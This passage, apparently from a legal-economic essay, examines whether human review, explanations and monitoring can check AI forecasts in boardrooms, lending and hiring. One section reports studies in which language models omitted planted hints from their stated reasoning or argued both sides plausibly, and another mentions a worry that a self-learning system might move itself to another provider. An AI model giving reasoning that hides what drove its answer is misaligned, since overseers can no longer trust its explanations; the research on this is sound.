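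Participants followed the models only loosely but still absorbed some of their discrimination. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those who saw the generic models' grades tended to favour men. Each grade had only a small effect on a choice, but the 477 people who saw the generic models made more than 5,700 choices, and the grades pushed all of these choices the same way. In the Commission's summary of the research, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

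The experiment does not show how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations, partly because "wrong" can mean either discriminatory or inaccurate. A recommendation to hire a man because he is a man is discriminatory, but it may correctly predict that he will add up more numbers. The models were also less opaque than the board's forecast, since participants saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

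Another reason discrimination is hard to catch case by case is that any single suggestion looks reasonable when the candidates are equally good, so the bias is visible only to someone who compares many suggestions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were qualified and had equal credentials. The researchers simulated AI suggestions with different degrees of racial bias, and participants' choices mirrored the bias.

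People other than recruiters and bankers are also reluctant to follow good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants made an identification and then received advice, which sometimes contradicted it. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

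### People stick to their first answer

The experiments' results seem to conflict on whether people trust machines too much or too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile them. It combines ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether a video was a deepfake and whether police would arrest a defendant again. The AI was right in 77% of cases and contradicted people's own judgments in about a third of cases.

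When the AI wrongly contradicted a person's correct first answer, people kept their answer 80% of the time. When it correctly contradicted a wrong first answer, they adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time. People usually kept their first answer whether or not it was correct, so the 80% figure alone is not good evidence that they could recognize wrong recommendations.

Even the 80% figure overstates how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, but it contradicted a correct first answer in only 13%. In the other 10%, people had already made the same mistake and had no reason to object. Assuming that nobody changed an answer the AI agreed with, reviewers caught 80% of the wrong recommendations in the first group and none in the second, for an overall hit rate of about 45%. The same calculation for correct recommendations gives a false-alarm rate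 of about 18%.

Berger and colleagues propose replacing review of the AI's answer with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points in the pooled data. The second person rejected wrong AI answers in 47% of conflicts, compared with 80% for people given the AI's advice, but agreed with right ones in 71%, compared with 34%. Accuracy rose overall because the AI was usually right. However, the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

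This result fits an earlier and broader one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). On average, a company that cared only about performance would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

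The average includes both gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a director would.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate at every task. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were about 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, four percentage points below the AI alone. People identifying birds in photographs were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This supports Langenbucher's view that directors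 have more to contribute when a forecast concerns a market they know, but it also means that the directors who most need a forecast may be the least able to check it.

### When review improves accuracy

The effect of a review on a yes/no decision can be calculated in one line. The board in the share offering faces such a decision if it only wants to know whether investors will pay at least the €800 million it needs. Overriding the model then means reversing its answer, so every override either corrects an error or introduces one.

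Let e be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, h the reviewer's hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The reviewer corrects a share e·h of all cases and spoils a share (1 − e)·f, so

change in accuracy = e·h − (1 − e)·f

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer with a hit rate of 50% corrects 50 of them. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 90 of the 900 right recommendations, a false-alarm rate of 10%, accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. With the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 2%, the reviewer wrongly overrides only 18, and accuracy rises from 90% to 93.2%.

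Review improves accuracy when e·h is greater than (1 − e)·f, which means that

h / f > (1 − e) / e

Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are correct. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer must override wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate of right ones. The ratio must exceed 19 if the model is wrong 5% of the time, and 99 if it is wrong 1% of the time. With a model that is 99% accurate, a reviewer who caught every error would still do more harm than good by overriding more than about one in a hundred of the right recommendations.

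Two of the experiments provide enough figures for this calculation. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment chose among several categories, so they could reject a wrong recommendation and still choose a wrong category. In the table, a hit for them therefore means that they chose the right category. The figures for Berger and colleagues are the estimates calculated above.

| Reviewers | Model's error rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy of model alone | Accuracy after review |
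|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 30% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 70% | 61.7% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 30% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 70% | 64.4% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 30% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 70% | 71.3% |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 23% | 45% | 18% | 77% | 73.5% |

Only the very experienced radiologists improved on the suggestions they reviewed, and by little more than one percentage point. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, their review would lower the accuracy of a 90% accurate model to 78.6%. The experts in *EduPanel* were better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. With their hit rate of 44% and false-alarm rate of 10%, they would have improved any model that was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time, if each objection had flipped a yes/no answer.

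Review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as models improve, although the hit and false-alarm rates will not stay fixed. Reviewers may trust a better model more and override it less often, which would lower the false-alarm rate but probably also the hit rate. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the reviewer's hit rate stays constant, the false-alarm rate must fall to one eleventh of its former level to keep the same ratio of correct to mistaken overrides.

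### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If a failed flotation costs a company €20 million and wrongly cancelling a good one costs €5 million, a cautious reviewer can be worth having despite making more mistakes. Imagine 1,000 recommendations to go ahead, made to many different companies, of which 100 are wrong. With a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, reviewers prevent 50 failures and save €1 billion. They also cancel 90 good offerings at a cost of €450 million. Accuracy falls to 86%, but the companies are €550 million better off. If the two costs were the other way round, the same reviewers would lose them €1.55 billion. The condition for a worthwhile review becomes

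h / f > ((1 − e) / e) × (cost of spoiling a right recommendation / cost of following a wrong one)

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed AI drafts by checking them against companies' financial statements. Its instructions valued each lookup at three minutes and each missed error at ten hours. Nine lookups, or 27 minutes, caught every planted error, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contained one. This result does not carry over directly to people. The task was also unusually easy to check because each lookup showed the true figure, whereas the board cannot look up what investors will pay.

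A reviewer may also know something that the model does not, such as that a competitor cancelled its own offering yesterday, as in the previous section's example. Overrides based on such facts can raise the hit rate with few additional false alarms, but many experiments exclude them by design. Gaudeul and colleagues limited their models to the details that participants also saw. The participants they interviewed thought their own strength was judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment gave them little chance to do so. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about directors who have fresh information, and stronger evidence about directors who look at the same figures as the model and simply disagree.

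Sometimes nobody can tell which recommendations were wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a system that scores recorded job interviews and may underrate some applicants. The employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act expects human overseers to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that views of what is fair differ and change over time. Without agreement on which recommendations are wrong, a reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate have no definite value.

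### From the laboratory to the boardroom

Participants in these experiments were doctors, recruiters, bankers, cadets and members of the public, who worked through many short cases, mostly alone. A board decides a few large matters as a group and can spend weeks and a good deal of money on each. More time and better outside evidence should raise the hit rate. Directors also risk personal liability, but that does not necessarily make them more accurate. A director who fears blame for following a bad forecast has a reason to override more often, which raises the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate.

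A field study shows how much working conditions matter. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*) spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of an American hospital. The radiologists made their own diagnosis first and then looked at an AI tool's result, which came without reasons and usually differed from theirs.

Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer regularly used the tool's results. They went back to the scan, enlarged the region that the tool had marked, changed the contrast and compared older images. When the tool marked three places that one doctor had not flagged, he accepted two marks and overruled one. The breast radiologists, who saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each, usually dismissed the results after a cursory look at them. Lebovitz and colleagues could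 not establish whether this harmed patients, because the hospital lacked full information on their later health. Later experiments with known diagnoses, such as Taib and colleagues', can measure errors but not how doctors behave on an ordinary working day.

The lung radiologists could check a black-box result against the scan, which was evidence independent of the tool. A board has comparable evidence if its banks can ask investors what they would pay. If it has only the forecast and its own expectations, it is closer to the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets who stuck to their first answer. It could still use part of the procedure Berger and colleagues propose by having each director write down a valuation before anyone sees the model's, and by asking an outside adviser who has seen neither the directors' valuations nor the model's to settle a large disagreement.

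Models also tend to be wrong more often in experiments than in practice. Researchers plant many errors because they need enough to measure how often reviewers catch them. In Taib and colleagues' test, almost half of the AI's results were wrong. People who see an error every few minutes may stay more alert than people who see one a year. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the tasks and participants researchers choose may not represent how organisations use AI.

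Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, argues that lawmakers should rely on human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand. A bank that decides thousands of loan applications a year could try to prove this by mixing in applications from past borrowers whose repayment record it knows, attaching wrong recommendations to some of them, and counting how many its loan officers override. A board deciding whether to take its company public cannot use this method to measure how often it catches wrong recommendations, because it makes that decision only once.

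## Whether explanations make the check possible

If the directors knew why the model forecast €650 million, they could question that reasoning much as they would question a lawyer's. One proposal is therefore to let boards use only models that people can explain. According to Langenbucher, Dubovitskaya and Buchholz consider black-box models impermissible and discuss explainable AI as a possible solution.

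The word "explainable" can describe either a model simple enough for a person to read or a complex model that comes with a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces afterwards. A rule requiring models to be explainable would forbid many more of them if post-hoc explanations did not count.

### Models that people can read

The analyst's regression is readable because it contains only one input and two coefficients. Short decision trees and point-based scorecards are readable in the same way. A director reading the regression can also see what it leaves out, such as the order book, but she cannot tell whether a higher return on equity makes investors pay more or merely tends to accompany something else they value.

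The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 article whose title begins *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. She argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also argued that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data are well structured and the variables meaningful.

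A company can test the second claim on its own problem. The analyst fits a readable model and a complex one to the same past offerings, then compares their forecasts for offerings not used to fit either model. If the readable model's typical error is €60 million and the complex model's is €50 million, the directors lose little by choosing the readable one. If the readable model's error is €150 million instead, a rule against complex models could lead the board into a failed offering.

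Models also become harder to read as they grow. All the coefficients in a regression with 200 variables are visible, but nobody can keep them all in mind, and a director who tries may overlook the one that matters.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

A post-hoc explanation describes one of a complex model's outputs without replacing the model. A common method uses a formula from game theory, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players who produced them. The method treats each input as a player and the model's output as the proceeds.

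Suppose a model scores the company's chances of reaching €800 million on a scale from 0 to 100. It uses two features, the planned return on equity and the prestige of the bank that manages the offering. The score is 10 with neither feature, 30 with the return alone, 20 with the bank alone and 60 with both. How much a feature adds depends on whether it enters first or second, so the method takes the average over both orders:

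| Order of entry | Return on equity adds | Bank's prestige adds |
|---|---|---|
| Return first, then bank | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Bank first, then return | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The return on equity therefore contributes 30 points and the bank 20. Together they account for the 50-point rise from the starting score of 10 to the final score of 60. With ten features there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually estimates the averages.

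A director learns from this that both features raised the score and that the return on equity raised it more. If the hours of sunshine had contributed 30 points, she would know to object. An attribution can also lead her to a fact she can check. If it traces most of a low valuation to the company's dependence on one customer, and the company has just signed two more, the analyst can correct the input and run the model again.

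The averages don't show how the features work together. In this model, each feature adds more to the score when the other is present. In a different model, the return might always add 30 points and the bank always 20. The attributions would still be 30 and 20, but if the company lost its prestigious bank, the score would fall to 30 in the first model and only to 40 in the second.

The phrase "without the return on equity" also needs interpretation, because a model usually cannot run with an input missing. The software fills in typical values from other companies, and an analyst who picks different companies can get different contributions. Post-hoc methods have also often given conflicting accounts of the same output from the same model, according to research cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

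Even a perfectly accurate attribution describes only the model, not the market. The bank's 20 points mean that the model's score rises with the bank's prestige, not that investors pay more because of the bank. The attribution would be just as correct if prestigious banks only picked strong companies.

The attribution also does not show whether the training data suit the company. The software calculates contributions from the model's outputs in the same way whether the model was trained on data from German machine-tool manufacturers or from American software companies during a boom.

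The method also divides the score only among the variables in the model. If investors care most about a pending lawsuit and the model has no data on lawsuits, the contributions of its variables will still add up exactly to the score. The explanation will look complete, and nothing in it will prompt a director to ask about the lawsuit.

Langenbucher argues that knowing the variables and weights does not help a director if the variable looks convincing and the mistake lies elsewhere. She adds that an explanation is useful only if it reveals the mistake, and that it can instead lead people to make it worse.

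### Asking what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs, usually a small one, that would have led to a different output. Suppose the model recommends going public when the score is at least 50. If the bank had been an ordinary one instead of the prestigious one, the score would have been 30, and the model would have recommended against going public.

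This explanation is easier to understand than an attribution, and it can show information that was lost in the averages. The director can see that the score would fall to 30, which distinguishes the first model from the one in which it would fall only to 40. But an ordinary return on equity would also have reversed the recommendation, by lowering the score to 20. A model with many inputs may have thousands of such counterfactuals, and whoever chooses which ones to display influences what the directors consider.

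Like an attribution, a counterfactual cannot include a variable that the model lacks, and the analyst can calculate it just as easily for a model with unsuitable data. Readers are even more likely to mistake it for a causal claim, because "with a better bank the score would have been higher" sounds like advice to hire a better bank. Langenbucher writes that research on causal AI offers a useful workaround in some cases, but mostly still provides counterfactual clues rather than the theory a director would expect from a human expert.

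Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 to help people understand an automated decision that affects them, contest it or get a better one next time. Knowing that a higher income would have led to acceptance is useful to a rejected applicant, but much less useful to a reviewer who has to decide whether the rejection was a mistake.

### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

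Mishra and colleagues tested written explanations on 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars, excluding professional dealers. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 German listings were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that a quarter of the advice was wrong. Half the participants saw a written explanation with the advice.

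The explanations made people follow correct advice more often, in 74.6% of cases compared with 69.9% without them. They did not help people reject wrong advice, which participants overrode in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, but only because people overrode less and the advice was usually right. Even with explanations, they would have done better to accept every recommendation.

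In the same experiment, half of the participants also saw two separate verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical data. Seeing these verdicts lowered the hit rate from 41.9% to 35.8%. People trusted the advice more when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had selected the listings so that agreement was no sign of accuracy. Agreement may well be informative outside the laboratory, so the experiment probably exaggerates the damage, but it shows that people can treat additional detail as reassurance.

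*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people assessed claims with an AI system's help. Some explanations gave reasons for the system's verdict and others described its uncertainty. Neither kind changed how often people followed wrong advice, although people rated both as more helpful than no explanation. One participant reported that the explanations sometimes helped them spot errors in the AI's logic, but this was too rare to affect the results. A director's feeling that an explanation helped is therefore poor evidence that it did.

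*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the clearest result in the other direction. People answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from a model that was right only 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes, and those who also read an explanation written by a language model recovered from 47.5%. The people who read explanations also agreed with the model's right answers far more often.

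The two experiments can be compared using the rates from the previous section. For the law school questions, a hit means the person chose the right answer after wrong advice.

| Task and support | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy after review | Accuracy of model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices, no explanation | 40.0% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 75% |
| Used-car prices, explanation | 37.7% | 25.4% | 65.4% | 75% |
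| Law school questions, no explanation | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Law school questions, explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% | 60% |

The tasks probably differ in how easily a reader can test the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can find errors in the argument by checking each step against the text. A buyer who reads that a car's mileage justifies its price has no such text to check. Mishra and colleagues cite research finding that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim independently than on whether they receive an explanation. This would also explain why, in a meta-analysis they cite, AI assistance improved performance but explanations added nothing on average.

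A forecast of what investors will pay resembles the used-car task more than the LSAT. If the explanation mentions the company's debt, the directors can confirm the amount, but they cannot look up how much the debt will affect what investors will pay.

Explanations can also be wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people classified buildings by architectural style. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate, both with the AI's help and afterwards when they worked alone. The paper cautions that people could judge such images for themselves, so the results might come from changes in trust rather than misunderstanding of the model.

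*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. People who had been wrong switched to the AI's right answer 48% of the time, while people who had been right switched to its wrong answer 34% of the time. They could therefore tell good suggestions from bad ones, but only to some degree.

Two older experiments had already given reasons for doubt. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had 457 American hospital clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. The highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning, but these clinicians'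 accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

In a test of readable models by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a regression. Some saw its variables and coefficients, while others saw only its forecast. Participants who saw the coefficients of a two-variable model were better at predicting its forecasts. But participants who saw coefficients were worse at noticing large mistakes, such as one about an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause.

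That result is a problem for a rule that allows only readable models, because the reviewers missed the error even though the explanation was complete and accurate. A board has more time than those participants and can ask an analyst to look for unusual cases. A readable model makes that search possible but does not ensure that anyone will do it.

### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can give several paragraphs of reasoning with a forecast, much as an adviser would in a written opinion, but the reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these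 cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint, so a long explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues found a related problem in 2025 without planting any hints. They asked models whether one quantity was larger than another, and also whether it was smaller. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering. Newer models may do better, but a board cannot tell from a single forecast whether the reasoning behind it has this flaw.

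An argument can be useful to a reviewer even if it played no part in producing the answer. The LSAT explanations helped people because readers could judge the arguments on their merits. Similarly, if a lawyer reaches a conclusion by instinct and then finds a precedent that supports it, the precedent still counts. But the director has few independent ways to judge an argument for a price forecast, so the argument's value depends largely on whether it describes what drove the forecast.

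### The right to an explanation in data protection law

The strongest legal right to an explanation belongs to the people affected by an automated decision, not to the person who reviews it. Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that information must contain.

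A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency invoked trade secrecy. It gave her a score and told her only that it had weighted certain personal data equally. The score indicated very good credit, although the assessment sent to the phone company had led to her rejection. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had to explain more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling considered the existing information sufficient.

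The Vienna court hearing the woman's complaint appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose her data, the formula, the values it had assigned to her and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let the woman verify this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule over twelve months.

The Court of Justice held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court also ruled that complex calculations do not release a company from its duty to explain.

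This does not ban black-box models. The court said that, for a credit profile, the Austrian judges could accept information about how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can get this information by rerunning the model with different inputs, without understanding its inner workings. But the word "actually" rules out an invented rationale, so a company that relies on a post-hoc method must be prepared to show that the method describes its model correctly. The court did not say how closely the explanation must match the model.

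The court found Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because, as a rule, it denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This helps when a supplier keeps its model secret, but does little if nobody can follow how the model works.

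The court based the right on its purpose, which is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. A counterfactual may be enough for that. If the woman learns that a different address would have produced a better score, she can correct a wrong address or argue that her address should not count. She does not need to know, as a lender's reviewer does, whether the model predicts defaults well. A company can therefore comply with the judgment and still have no good way to check its model's recommendations. A board that wants an explanation of a price forecast cannot rely on the judgment at all and has to get one through its contract with the supplier.

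### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right does not apply if a person makes the decision with a machine's help, but the AI Act covers some of these cases. Article 86, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

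Annex III covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems listed under point 2 of the annex, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It does not cover a forecast of the company's own share price.

Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, not of the model's calculations. An employer might comply by saying that a system ranked the applicants, that a recruiter interviewed the top five and that the rejected applicant lacked a required qualification. But if the recruiter just followed the ranking, the ranking is a main element of the decision, and the employer will find it hard to explain the decision meaningfully without knowing why the system ranked the applicants as it did. The provision is therefore harder to comply with for employers whose reviewers contribute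 little. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which would rule out a bare description of the procedure.

Recent amendments have made it unclear when people can start using the right. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply from the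 Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, and an employer could argue that until they apply, there is no high-risk system to explain.

### When company law should require explainability

German boards have no equivalent provision on when they need an explainable model, so scholars have had to derive an answer from the general duty of care. Dubovitskaya and Buchholz would ban unexplainable models, while Strohn would allow them. Langenbucher quotes him as describing an uncontrollable risk within a delimited area, which suggests he would have the board confine the risk rather than try to eliminate it.

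Langenbucher thinks the answer depends on what the board uses the model for. When a forecast is only one element of a business decision and its possible error is a known unknown, she thinks explainability matters only if it would significantly reduce the risk. This condition fits the experimental evidence well, since explanations helped some reviewers a great deal and others not at all. Directors considering a share offering would ask whether an explanation is likely to point them to something they can check, such as an outdated customer list. If it would only show that credit ratings and market conditions matter, they have little reason to pay for it or to accept a less accurate model to get it.

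Her answer is different for a bank's risk management, where the law may require forecasts to be reproducible. She points out that the minimum requirements issued by BaFin, the German financial supervisor, explicitly address explainability. A bank that stores its neural network and the original inputs can often reproduce a risk estimate exactly without learning why the estimate is high. Storing the model is therefore not enough to show the supervisor that the bank understands its risks.

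Langenbucher's other exception is discrimination, where the law may also require an explanation. But an attribution is an unreliable test for discrimination. If the developers removed gender from the data, gender's attributed contribution is zero, even if the model uses employment gaps or first names to much the same effect. Comparing how the model treats men and women is more likely to reveal that effect.

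The explanation matters once someone has found such a pattern. Under EU law, a company can sometimes defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A lender might be able to justify weighing existing debts even if this affects one group more than another. It cannot make that argument if it does not know whether the model used the applicants' debts or their first names.

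## Monitoring: checking results over many cases

Monitoring means tracking a model's results over many cases instead of checking each recommendation. A lender, for example, can wait until borrowers have repaid or defaulted, then count how often its credit model was wrong. Monitoring requires neither an explanation of the model nor a reviewer's opinion of any single case, so a company can use it on a black-box model in the same way as on a simple regression.

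### Who proposes monitoring

Strohn (2018), in *Die Rolle des Aufsichtsrats beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, argues that nobody can blame a management board for being unable to see inside a self-learning system, because that is a consequence of using one. But the board may still be at fault for introducing the system at all, for noticing too late that it was going wrong, or for failing to set up and test an effective monitoring system. Strohn bases the duty to monitor on section 91(2) of the Stock Corporation Act, which requires the board to detect developments that threaten the company's survival at an early stage. Many models could lose money for years without threatening the company's survival, so for them the duty would have to come from the general standard of care in section 93.

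In her 2023 editorial, Langenbucher treats monitoring as part of what she calls technical product control. The company has to check the model continually, look for errors and react if necessary, much as it would with any other machine. She wants directors to do this in addition to examining forecasts critically, so she sees monitoring as a supplement to the plausibility check.

Other proposals come from consumer protection. Martini (2019), in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, a report for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, borrows from pollution law, which imposes continuing duties on the operators of industrial plants. He would require anyone who uses learning software in areas that affect fundamental rights to test its results before use and to keep checking afterwards that the results comply with the law. Zweig and Krafft (2019),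 in a study published by the same federation, divide systems into risk classes. They call for constant monitoring of the system as a black box in one class, but consider this insufficient in a higher-risk class, where they would allow only systems whose decisions people can trace.

### From a tolerated error rate to suspension

Monitoring begins with a decision about how many errors to accept. Suppose a lender earns €500 on each loan that is repaid and loses €8,000 on each default. It counts a recommendation to lend as wrong if the borrower defaults. With an error rate of 5%, it earns an average of €75 per loan:

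0.95 × 500 − 0.05 × 8,000 = 75

With an error rate of 8%, the lender loses €180 per loan. It breaks even at just under 6%, so it might decide to tolerate 5%. It should set this limit before seeing any results, because managers who like the model may otherwise justify whatever error rate it has. Price forecasts also need a definition of error, since almost every forecast is slightly off. A board could count a valuation as wrong if it misses the eventual price by more than 15%.

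The lender then records every recommendation with its date, the inputs, the model version and the reviewer's decision, and adds the outcome later. Martini thinks the law should require such logs for software that can cause lasting damage. In less sensitive areas, he would consider letting operators decide how much to record, but an operator with inadequate logs would lose in court if nobody could establish what had happened. A post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that a company must be able to show which data and configuration the system relied on for any consequential decision, though its directors should not have to explain every parameter of a neural network.

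Once it has enough outcomes, the lender compares the observed error rate with the tolerated one. A higher rate is a reason to investigate, but the model may not be at fault. Staff may have entered incomes incorrectly, or a recession may have caused defaults that no model would have predicted. Martini cautions that a single test result may indicate a fault that does not exist. In the meantime, the lender can have its loan officers look at individual recommendations again. Martini also envisages a human review when there are signs of error.

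If the investigation confirms that the model has got worse, the lender suspends it and returns to its previous method until the supplier fixes the problem. It can do this only if its staff still know how to use that method. Strohn doubts that switching off a self-learning system solves the problem, because he thinks the network could move to another provider by itself. That concern hardly applies to a credit model that only calculates scores.

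### How many outcomes the comparison needs

Even a sound model will sometimes make more errors than usual by chance, so the lender has to decide how much evidence it needs. Suppose the supplier promised an error rate of 5%, but the true rate is 8%. The lender accepts a 5% risk of raising the alarm about a model that is keeping the promise. It also wants an 80% chance of noticing a model that is running at 8%, which statisticians call a power of 80%. The normal approximation, which treats the number of errors as if it followed a bell curve, gives the number of outcomes the lender needs:

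n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / (0.08 − 0.05)]² ≈ 383

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. In 383 loans, a model with a 5% error rate makes about 19 errors on average, and one with an 8% error rate makes about 31. The lender investigates if it counts 27 or more errors.

If 100 loans mature each week, the lender has enough outcomes in less than four weeks. A board that makes four comparable decisions a year would need about 96 years. The next table shows how the number of outcomes needed changes with the true error rate if the promised rate stays at 5%.

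| True error rate | Known outcomes needed | Time needed at four decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 3,120 | 780 years |
| 8% | 383 | 96 years |
| 10% | 150 | 38 years |
| 20% | 22 | 5.5 years |

The approximation is rough for small numbers, and an exact calculation for the last row gives 27 outcomes, or almost seven years. A board can therefore find out within a few years that a model is terrible, but not that it is somewhat worse than promised. A short record is weak evidence even if it is perfect. If a model has been right in all 20 of the board's decisions over five years, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

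Accurate models take longer to monitor because their errors are rare. If the supplier promised an error rate of 1% and the true rate is 1.6%, the lender needs about 2,000 outcomes to detect the difference, even though the proportional increase is the same as from 5% to 8%. Testing more often makes false alarms more likely. A lender that tests a fresh batch of loans every month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing is wrong. It can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it will then take longer to notice a real problem.

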